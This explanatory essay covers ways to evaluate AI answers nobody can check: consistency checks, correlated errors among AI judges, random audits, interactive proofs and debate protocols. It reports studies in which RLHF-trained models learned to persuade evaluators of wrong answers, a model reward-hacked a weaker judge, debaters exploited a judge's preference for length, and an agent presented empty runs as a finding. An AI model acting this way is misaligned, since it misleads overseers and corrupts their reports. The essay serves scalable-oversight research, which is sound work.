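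The Forecasting Research Institute uses Brier scores, where lower is better, to compare language models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 on its ForecastBench test and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The institute adjusted the scores for question difficulty because the human forecasts came from 2024 and the models had answered other questions since. Extending the trend, it expected models to match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Models have improved a great deal since that comparison, so the gap doesn't show how they compare with superforecasters now.

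Forecasting questions about past events can be scored immediately, but the answers may be in a model's training data. Questions about future events avoid this problem, but developers have to wait for the answers, and a model that makes a ten-year forecast will be long out of use by the time the forecast can be scored. Good scores on questions that resolve within months are some evidence of how well a model makes longer forecasts, though longer forecasts may require different skills. In the meantime, an examiner can at least test whether a model's forecasts are consistent with one another.

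## What can be learned from AI answers that no one can check?

Comparing two forecasts of the same event can reveal an error years before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a certain bill will become law by 2030 and, when asked separately, a 60% chance that it won't. The two probabilities should sum to 100%, but they sum to 120%. Whatever the true probability is, at least one of the forecasts is too high by 10 percentage points or more, though nobody can yet tell which one.

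*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turned this idea into a general method. The examiner looks for a group of questions whose correct answers must obey some rule, even though nobody knows what they are. If the model's answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong.

The first tests were on chess, where programs are already superhuman. The program Leela Chess Zero rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Without pawns or castling, rotating the board doesn't affect the game, so it shouldn't change the rating. In 200,000 such positions, a rotation or reflection changed Leela's rating by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, which let White force checkmate, it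 put Black's chance at 0%, and a novice can see that the two estimates conflict.

These failures were rare, but deliberate searching found more of the serious ones. Fluri and colleagues searched for positions where the ratings disagreed, keeping those with the largest disagreements and varying them. This found up to nine times more failures than random sampling. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only three to seven.

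Language models did much worse at forecasting. The table shows how often two models of the time seriously broke each rule. For an event and its opposite, "seriously" means that the two probabilities added up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, told to consider the opposite question |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite sum to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
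| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Running totals never fall, and record times never rise | 42.0% | 16.0% | Not tested |
| Conditional probabilities fit together | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The last column shows that a model can improve on the rule it is working on without becoming more consistent in general.

The method also works on judgements that have no agreed answer. People can disagree about who deserves bail and still agree that an extra crime shouldn't help a suspect get it. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then changed each suspect's criminal record and asked again. In 78 cases, the model refused bail but granted it to the same suspect with a worse record.

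### What a consistent forecaster can get wrong

Perfect consistency does not prove that an AI's answers are true. A chess program that called every position a draw would pass all of Fluri and colleagues' consistency tests for chess. Similarly, a forecaster could take a novel set in 2030 and give a 100% chance to everything that happens in it and 0% to everything else. If the plot has no contradictions, these forecasts would obey every law of probability, but nearly all of them could be false.

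Consistency might still be a useful sign if the models that contradict themselves least also tend to forecast best. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested this with eight language models, ten consistency rules, and questions whose outcomes the examiners knew but which came too late to be in the models' training data. It measured a model's inconsistency by the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against it. For example, someone who gives a bill a 60% chance of passing and a 60% chance of failing should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it passes, and 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if it fails. The gambler sells both tickets for $1.20, pays out one dollar whatever happens, and keeps 20 cents.

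The models that lost less to such bets generally had better Brier scores, but the strength of the relationship depended on the rule. Losses under the rule that the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B if A happens, should equal the chance of both predicted Brier scores best, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For the rule that the chances of an event and its opposite should add up to 1, the correlation was 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second.

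One reason may be how easily a poor forecaster can satisfy each rule. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes the test of opposites but fails the multiplication rule, because half of 50% is 25%, not 50%. Paleka and colleagues also caution that they tested few forecasters, and that better models may be both more consistent and more accurate.

They then tried to make a model more accurate by making it more consistent. Their program asked GPT-4o mini several related questions and adjusted the answers until they were consistent with one another. This made the model's forecasts more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably on the other rules, and did not reliably make them more accurate.

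The bill example suggests why. Lowering both forecasts from 60% to 50% reduces the average Brier score from 0.26 to 0.25, whether or not the bill passes. The gain is certain but tiny, and the corrected forecasts are no more informative about the bill than a coin flip.

### From easier questions to harder ones

Another approach is to give the model hard questions with known answers and hide those answers from the judge until the judging is done. This measures how well the judge can evaluate the model without the answers, or how well results on easy questions predict results on hard ones.

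Most experiments of this kind train a model on easy examples and test whether it improves on hard ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted questions from six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty. Training on one level helped less as the test questions got further from that level, whether those questions were harder or easier.

*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found better transfer on a narrower set of tasks, such as planning, that can each be drawn as a network of points and links. After training on 802 cases, each with at most 14 points and links combined, the models also improved on larger networks with every training method except the simplest, imitating example answers. Transfer was weaker when the same procedure was presented in a different form.

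The two results are compatible. A five-step plan is harder than a three-step plan mostly because it has more steps of the same kind, whereas a hard benchmark question may need an idea that no easy question needs. Success on small cases is therefore better evidence about large cases of the same problem than about a different problem that experts find harder. Unsolved problems often need a new idea too, since people would probably have solved them already if more of the usual steps were enough.

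*MetaLint* (2025) shows another way transfer can fail. It trained a small model to spot code that violates good practice, using easy violations that each came with a written description of the rule, so that the model could be tested on harder violations of other rules. When the model was trained on the same 50,000 examples with only a general instruction to find problems, it scored 0% on the hard cases. Strict scoring may explain part of that failure, since the model had to identify the right type of violation. Still, the transfer depended on someone being able to write down the rule, which nobody can do for many superhuman tasks.

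A cautious examiner could extrapolate one level at a time. Suppose a model scores 96%, 92% and 85% on three increasingly hard sets of questions. A standard curve through those scores predicts about 74% on the fourth set. The examiner publishes this prediction before grading the fourth set with the answer key. If several such predictions come true, they are decent evidence that a prediction one level further will hold, but not that a prediction five levels further will.

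A model without the ability could still pass at every level. Most hard questions with known answers have published solutions, which the model may have read. Its accuracy could then decline gradually up to the hardest questions with published answers and collapse just beyond them, where the examiner has no answer key. New questions with unpublished answers would reduce this risk, but someone must still be able to answer them.

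### When several models agree

If no one can check a model's answer, we can ask another model. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is correct if the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and fall at random on the three wrong options, they will give the same wrong answer to only one question in 300. In the middle row of this table, both models are wrong on 5% of questions, and they choose the same wrong option on 60% of those.

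| Errors | Both right | Same wrong answer | Chance that a shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 81% | 0.3% | 99.6% |
| Partly shared | 85% | 3% | 96.6% |
| Identical | 90% | 10% | 90% |

With independent errors, agreement cuts the risk of a wrong answer from 10% to 0.4%. With identical errors, the second model adds nothing.

The 60% in the middle row comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On another collection, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42% against 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different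 companies and had different designs. One pair of models, from two companies with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the overlap with a score called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

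Chance agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were independent. In the table above, it is 81.3%. The partly shared models agree on 88% of questions, counting both right and wrong answers, so their CAPA is (0.88 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.36. CAPA is 0 for independent models and 1 for identical ones. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that split their probability between the same options count as similar even if they choose different answers.

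Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by ability and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more able groups had higher CAPA scores. Question difficulty explained little of this increase, since similarity rose only slightly on harder questions. The rise in similarity with ability is a problem for anyone hoping that a panel of the best models will become a safer judge as the models improve.

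The same paper used the hidden-key method to test models as judges. Nine models graded the written answers of 39 others to difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between mark and similarity. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because a good judge resembles other good models. After allowing for accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. For instance, a large Qwen model overrated both a small Qwen model and a Llama model, and ranked them in the wrong order. It judged the small Qwen model right 71% of the time and the Llama model 67%, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions they scored 41% and 51%.

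Kim and colleagues found a further bias that matters more for superhuman AI. A judge that grades answers by whether they match its own overrates weaker models, because it accepts mistakes it would have made too. It also underrates stronger models, because it rejects right answers to questions it would have got wrong.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) provides similar evidence. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 was right, but a majority vote can't pick out a correct answer that only a few models give. The comparison is a little unfair to voting, because weak models' votes counted as much as strong models' votes, and someone without an answer key wouldn't know which model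 was best.

Sharing answers between models can make their answers worse. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) considers a model that may adopt answers from an outside source. Two sources that are wrong equally often can do different amounts of damage, because the model adopts more of a source's errors when they resemble the ones it was already inclined to make. An AI that asks a similar AI to review its work may therefore become more confident in a mistake.

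Different models can still learn from each other. When Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on the answers of weaker ones, the stronger models became more accurate than their teachers, averaging 82.5% against 79.2%. The gains were largest where teacher and student had made different mistakes. Disagreement can also help with grading. If two models give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one is wrong, so disagreement exposes errors as reliably as inconsistency does. The safest use of a second model may be to find questions that need more work.

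### Answers that people approve of

Companies commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate answers, a second program learns to predict their ratings, and the model learns to produce answers that this program rates highly. This rewards good answers as long as people can tell them from bad ones, but otherwise it rewards any answer that looks good.

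Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Evaluators approve 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, for a total of 60 approvals. Training then teaches the model to write more persuasively without teaching it any new facts. Evaluators now approve 85% of the right answers and 55% of the wrong ones, for a total of 73 approvals. The approval rate has risen by 13 points while accuracy has stayed the same, and the share of approved answers that are right has fallen from 80% to 70%.

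*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found this effect in experiments on answering questions and writing programs. Training on an imperfect prediction of human ratings taught the models to persuade evaluators even when their output was wrong, although nobody had asked them to deceive anyone. To test whether the imperfect reward was to blame, the researchers also trained models that were rewarded only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. The question-answering model was not rewarded for explaining its answers well, and evaluators who read its weak explanations often said they were unsure.

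So approval is a poor measure of ability, because approval and correctness can each rise without the other. It resembles the cross-entropy score, which a spoofer can raise without simulating the circuit, except that here training produces the spoof without anyone designing it. The experiments had to use tasks with known answers, because otherwise nobody could have counted the wrong answers that evaluators approved. On tasks beyond human ability, the same training could have the same effect, and nobody would be able to measure it.

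An expert's approval of an AI answer is more trustworthy if the model was never trained on such approval. A model trained only on verified results has at least not been optimised to persuade the expert who reads its proof or diagnosis. Few commercial language models are trained this way.

### Two tied models, 17 points apart

Benchmarks use questions with fixed answers, so their scores don't depend on human approval. A developer who claims that a model is superhuman at science often cites a benchmark score as evidence, but the claim also covers science questions with no answer key.

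A model can score well on a benchmark because it has already seen the questions. If a fifth of the questions and answers leaked into the training data, a model that could otherwise answer half the questions would score 60% instead of 50%. Even without a leak, developers can tune a model to a test by training it on many questions in the same style. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye of Epoch AI compare this to teaching a school pupil to the SAT. They add that benchmarks tend to contain only work that is easy to grade.

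Some benchmarks are also faulty. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch had recently reviewed eight benchmarks. It verified one, found three flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four.

Epoch tried to measure real ability more closely by giving models its own staff's work, such as planning research, analysing data and designing graphics. Graders marked the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of employees, where 100% means Epoch could safely hand the task over. In the first round, in October 2026, six models attempted eleven tasks, and the best two averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that 65% doesn't mean the models had done two-thirds of the job, because they may have met mostly the easier requirements. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so severely that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then reported the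 empty runs as an important finding about the models it was testing.

In November Epoch tested newer models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's own work, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task. Models also ranked their own output above better work by people, which is another reason not to rely on them to grade themselves.

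Nothing in the study shows that tuning to benchmarks explains the 17 points. An index can also hide differences between abilities. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) breaks down the index for two earlier models. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but trailed it on software engineering, 164 to 167. In late November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on another new test of professional work. The test has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law. It had been public for less than a month, so there had been little time to tune a model to it.

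Epoch's study therefore doesn't establish which model is better in general. It does show that a tie on an index is weak evidence of how two models compare on a particular job, even one that people can do and grade. The same kind of score is even weaker evidence for a claim about work that nobody can grade.

### Settling a few cases at any cost

Sometimes an answer can be checked in principle, but checking takes too much work to do every time. A laboratory might need six months to test one proposed drug, or a team of mathematicians might need a year to work through one proof. An examiner can choose a few answers at random and check those fully, however much work that takes. The team that certified random bits from Quantinuum's machine did this by scoring only a sample of the strings.

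If a share r of all answers is wrong, the chance that n random audits find at least one error is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If 5% of answers are wrong, 60 randomly chosen audits have a 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one wrong answer. The size of the batch hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample, so 60 audits are as informative about a million answers as about ten thousand.

An examiner who finds no errors in 60 audits can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the answers are wrong, but some may still be. If 1% were wrong, 60 audits would find no errors more than half the time. Ruling out an error rate of 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 audits, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. At $10,000 an audit, those would cost $3 million and $30 million. A single error among 60 is harder to interpret, since the true rate could plausibly be well under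 1% or as high as 8%.

The calculation assumes that the examiner draws the sample at random from all the answers the claim covers, after the system has committed to them. If the developer chooses the cases, or replaces answers once it knows which ones the examiner will check, the audits provide no evidence about the rest. Sampling after the system commits also reduces the problem of models that behave differently under test, because the examiner hasn't yet chosen which answers to audit when the model produces them. However, a model may still be able to identify the answers that nobody could ever audit.

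The result also applies only to questions like those in the batch. A model could answer 10,000 routine questions correctly, fail the 20 that required superhuman ability, and still pass, because 60 random audits would probably include none of the 20. An examiner who cares about the hard cases has to sample them separately, with about 60 audits for them alone to get the same assurance.

Above all, the calculation assumes that auditors recognize every error they examine. If they notice only half, the chance of finding at least one error in 60 audits falls from 95% to 78%, and the examiner needs about 120 audits to compensate. More audits help only if auditors have some chance of noticing each error. If all the auditors share a misconception with the model, perhaps because they use similar AI tools, they will pass the same wrong answers every time, and increasing the number of audits from 60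 to 10,000 will not help.

When audits can establish the correct answers, they can also measure how far to trust evidence that is easier to gather, such as agreement between models. An examiner could audit 60 answers on which several models agreed and 60 on which they disagreed, and see how often each group was right. Agreement might prove a reliable sign of correctness in contract law but a poor one in toxicology. Kim and colleagues similarly recommend comparing each AI judge with known answers, for each model it grades, before relying on its marks.

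But the examiner learns this only about questions that somebody can eventually settle. A sufficiently expensive experiment will show whether a new material conducts electricity at room temperature. If an AI recommends one of two national strategies, however, the country can follow only one, and nobody could find out how the other would have turned out, however much they spent.

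## Can a stronger AI prove its answers to a weaker judge?

In an audit, the examiner does all the work of checking a finished answer. An AI that knows more than its examiner could do some of that work by replying to questions about its answer. One objection is that an AI that can produce a convincing wrong answer can probably defend it convincingly too.

Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier asks unpredictable questions of a prover that may have unlimited computing power and may lie in every reply. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) defines such a proof as complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it of a false one, each within a stated chance of error. The trapdoor test of quantumness also relies on questioning, but unlike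 the sum-check protocol, it is sound only if the prover cannot solve a certain hard problem.

### Catching a liar with random numbers

Suppose a prover claims to know what a formula adds up to over every combination of 0s and 1s. Take this one:

g(x, y, z) = x + 2xy + 3yz

Its eight values add up to 14. Eight numbers are easy to add, but a formula with 100 variables has about 10^30 values to add. Sum-check lets the verifier confirm the total without adding them up. The arithmetic wraps around at a prime number, here 101, so 101 counts as 0.

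1. The prover claims that the total is 14. It adds up g over y and z, leaves x open, and sends the result, 8x + 3. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 for x and checks that 3 + 11 = 14.
2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100 for x, say 5, which makes 8x + 3 equal 43. The prover must now show that g(5, y, z) adds up to 43. It sends 23y + 10, and the verifier checks that 10 + 33 = 43.
3. The verifier picks 3 for y, which gives 79. The prover sends 9z + 35, and the verifier checks that 35 + 44 = 79.
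4. The verifier picks 2 for z, which gives 53. It then works out g(5, 3, 2) directly from the formula, gets 5 + 30 + 18 = 53, and accepts.

Now suppose that a liar claims a total of 15. To pass the check at each step, it has to send something other than the true expression:

| Random choice | True expression | Its value | Liar's expression | Its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 5 | 8x + 3 | 43 | 9x + 3 | 48 |
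| y = 3 | 23y + 10 | 79 | 28y + 10 | 94 |
| z = 2 | 9z + 35 | 53 | 24z + 35 | 83 |

The liar passes all three sum checks (3 + 12 = 15, for example), but ends up claiming that g(5, 3, 2) is 83. The verifier finds that it is 53 and rejects the claim.

The liar escapes only if a random number gives the false expression and the true one the same value. Each expression here is a straight line, and two different lines cross at most once, so the chance is at most 1 in 101 per round and about 3% over three rounds. For 100 variables and a 20-digit prime, the chance is at most 1 in 10^17. Formulas with squares or higher powers produce curves that can cross more than once. *Verifying Computations with Streaming Interactive Proofs* (2011) proves for a related protocol that the risk grows only in proportion to the number of rounds and the highest power.

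The prover must not be able to predict the random numbers. A liar who knew that the verifier would pick 5 could send 64x + 26. This passes the first check, because 26 + 90 is 116, which wraps around to 15. At x = 5 it gives 346, which wraps around to 43, the true value. The liar could then answer every later question honestly.

Sums like this can express hard questions. If 1 means yes and 0 means no, multiplication stands for "and" while 1 − x stands for "not x". A formula can therefore equal 1 for every combination of values that solves a logic puzzle and 0 for every other combination, so adding up its values over all combinations counts the solutions. An AI that says a puzzle has no solution often can't give a short written proof, but in principle it could use sum-check to prove that the total is 0.

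*State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, states the reach of such methods as IP = PSPACE, which Adi Shamir proved in 1992. IP is the set of yes-or-no questions with an interactive proof whose verifier needs only polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the set that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Shamir's theorem says that the two sets are the same. One question in this set is who wins a game of Go, on a board of any size, if both sides play perfectly and the number of moves has a limit. However, the theorem gives the prover unlimited time, so it doesn't follow that a real AI could carry out the prover's side.

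Questions that depend on human judgement pose a further obstacle. At the end of sum-check, the verifier has to calculate g(5, 3, 2), although the variables originally meant only yes or no. It can do this if g is a formula, but not if g is a person's opinion. A doctor can say whether a treatment suits a patient with diabetes or one without, but not a patient whose value for diabetes is 5. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, treat human judgement as a black box, and point out that IP = PSPACE is false for computations that can consult one.

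### Adding an opponent

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way around this obstacle. Two AIs answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which AI gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

Counting primes shows how a debate can shrink a dispute. Suppose Alice says there are 78,499 primes below a million, when there are actually 78,498. Bob asks her to split her total between the two halves of the range. She has to put the extra prime somewhere, so she says 41,538 for the lower half and 36,961 for the upper. Bob knows that the upper figure is one too high and asks her to split that half. After about 20 splits, they are left with a single number that Alice calls prime and Bob does not. The judge can test that number without counting any primes.

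Sum-check uses random numbers to expose the lie, while in a debate Bob leads the judge to it. A debate's final question can therefore be anything the judge can answer, including whether a sentence in a contract is fair.

Irving and colleagues proved that for any question in PSPACE, debate can lead a suitable polynomial-time judge to the right answer. Without a second debater, the same judge could handle only answers it can check alone, such as the factors of a number. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to look at only a few places in the debate, and that the number of places grows with the logarithm of the question's length.

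These theorems assume that both debaters play perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power, and that the judge decides the last step correctly. Irving and colleagues call their result an analogy for what people and AI models might do. For real debates, they rely on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say only experiments can show where this is true. In their small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal.

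### A flaw that neither side can find

Bob could show that Alice's count of the primes was wrong because he knew the right count for every part of the range. With limited computing power, he may know that her count is wrong without knowing which part of the range contains the error.

Suppose Alice says that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. Bob can run a fast test that shows the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal its factors. Alice divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims of each one that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. To win, Bob has to identify it, then do the same each time Alice divides the range he picked into smaller ones, which amounts to factoring the number. If he guesses wrong even once, he is disputing a true claim and loses.

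Alice doesn't need to know where the factor is either. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem and notes that it arose on its own in earlier experiments.

The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by requiring Alice to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob then names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Alice can no longer rely on ten vague claims about ranges, because she would have to rule out the possible factors one by one, and there are far too many. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the honest side can then win with little more computation than the argument takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements needed does not grow with the length of the argument.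 One of their protocols also lets the judge question separate copies of each debater, which cannot coordinate their answers.

The theorem also extends to judgements on which people disagree. Suppose the debaters are reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study, claiming that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in its methods, and Bob objects. The judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. The allowed difference depends on how sensitive the final conclusion is to small changes in such percentages. If the conclusion's probability can shift by no more than the individual percentages do, the published protocol allows a difference of 1/600 and requires about 20 million judgements to measure it. This number doesn't grow, but it can still be impractically large. Better proofs could probably reduce it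 a great deal.

Requiring a complete argument is also a serious restriction, because a powerful AI may reach a conclusion for which there is no argument that is short enough to manage and that people can check step by step.

### Betting on subclaims

The 2025 paper drops that requirement by changing Bob's job. In prover-estimator debate, Alice still breaks her claim into subclaims, but Bob only has to estimate the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. If she is right, she earns points in proportion to his error. The debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches a question that a person can judge.

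Bob can give the claim about each of the ten ranges a 90% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the factor is, so she will probably pick a range without one, where 90% is only slightly too low. She then earns very little, even though Bob never finds the flaw.

Bob's new freedom also lets him cast doubt on an honest Alice's correct argument by giving all her subclaims low probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore prove that honesty wins only under two conditions. Alice must be able to answer every subclaim that her argument uses, and her argument must be stable, so that small doubts about the subclaims add up to only a limited doubt about the conclusion. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it stays true even if a few are discounted. They calculate that doubt about this conclusion is at most four times the doubt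 about each study. A proof with 100 essential steps is much less stable, since an error in any step could invalidate it.

If the conditions don't hold, the protocol rejects correct arguments, but Bob can still win against false ones. For someone deciding whether to trust an answer, rejecting a correct argument is safer than accepting a false one.

The conditions are demanding, however. If doubt can grow fourfold at each level of a ten-level debate, the theorem guarantees that Alice gives the right answer 95% of the time only if each condition fails on at most one question in about 420 million. Bob's computation also grows steeply with the number of subclaims at each level, as the factor in the theorem rises from 128 for two subclaims to more than ten billion for ten. An earlier version of the proof also defined stability incorrectly, an error that three of the paper's authors found and fixed.

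Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate needs two equally able AIs, one of which tells the truth. They show that a single prover is enough if the conclusion would still hold if a small share of the human judgements were wrong. The verifier can then check a random sample of those judgements. If the conclusion can tolerate errors in 1% of them, the number of checks is on the order of a hundred, apart from technical factors. No such method works for every computation, because if a conclusion depends on every judgement, the verifier must check them all.

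### Models that prove their own answers

For some tasks, a model can supply a proof with its answer, without a debate. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with a small language model that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers.

The greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6. The model supplies the numbers −1 and 3 as its proof, because −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. The verifier checks this equation and confirms that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any number that divides both must also divide −1 × 84 + 3 × 30, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. If the model had answered 3, no proof would have worked, because adding multiples of 84 and 30 always gives a multiple of 6. If it had answered 12, the verifier would have rejected the answer because 12 doesn't divide 30.

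This guarantee holds for every pair of numbers and every model, including one trained to deceive the verifier, because it depends only on the verifier's rules. Test accuracy gives no such guarantee, because a model that is right 99.8% of the time may still be wrong about the pair a user cares about.

Being right did not make the models good at proving it, as tests on 1,000 new pairs of numbers up to 10,000 showed:

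| Training | Correct | Correct and proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | Not applicable |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples that also showed the intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

In the second row, the model gave hundreds of correct answers that it could not prove. A failed proof is therefore a reason to withhold trust, but weak evidence that the answer is wrong.

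The method applies in principle to any task that has an interactive proof, which by Shamir's theorem includes every question in PSPACE. But somebody first has to define the right answer exactly, write a verifier for the task and prove that the verifier is sound. Calculations, many search problems and theorems stated in Lean qualify. Nobody has written such a verifier for claims like "this is the best treatment for the patient". Amit and colleagues also had to train a model for one task at a time.

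### Debates in front of real judges

Debate is meant for questions like that one. Researchers have tested it on questions whose answers they knew but the judges did not. They usually compare it with "consultancy", in which one adviser argues for a single answer, whether or not that answer is right.

In early experiments, whether debate helped depended on what the judge could see. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) reviews experiments in which the debaters had read a text hidden from the judge. Debate beat consultancy in these experiments, partly because the debaters could quote the relevant passages. When the judge had the same information as the debaters but was less able, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. The second case is closer to judging a superhuman AI, whose advantage may not come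 from a text it can quote.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which judges with a single adviser agreed with it more often as it became more capable. Because the adviser argued for the wrong answer in half the cases, the judges became less accurate.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested when debate helps a less able judge that can see everything. One model solved a programming problem or visual puzzle, a second copy of it criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. They scored the judge on how well it recognised both right and wrong solutions. Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three of five pairings of models. In the other two, the score changed by 1.4 and −0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance.

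In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but if the pattern holds, the judge must be able to check the objections however capable the critic is. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so almost all the benefit came from the first criticism.

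Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people in total. Each question asked participants to choose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological development that few people know well, such as "mirror life". Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three short turns each.

| What the judges saw | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
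| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| A single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, followed by a weighted group vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains in the first and last rows were statistically significant, and the other two changes were not. Debate clearly moved people towards the truth, but only slightly. The percentages in the first row suggest a group of about 92 people. If a group that size guessed, with a 50% chance of being right each time, it would do at least as well about one time in eleven.

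AI judges gave mixed results in the same study. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, narrowly missing statistical significance. A different format may suit weak judges better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. The weakest judge did 6.3% better than with debate, but two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse.

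These experiments used models that had not been trained to win debates. Training could make the debaters more helpful or teach them to exploit the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When the judge read each solution and decided whether to reward it, the model learned to win approval for wrong answers, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the model also had to play a critic who attacked the solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

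The two-point gain matters less than the fact that accuracy did not fall as training continued, because without an answer key nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. But the result depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

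### What "correct" means in the theorems

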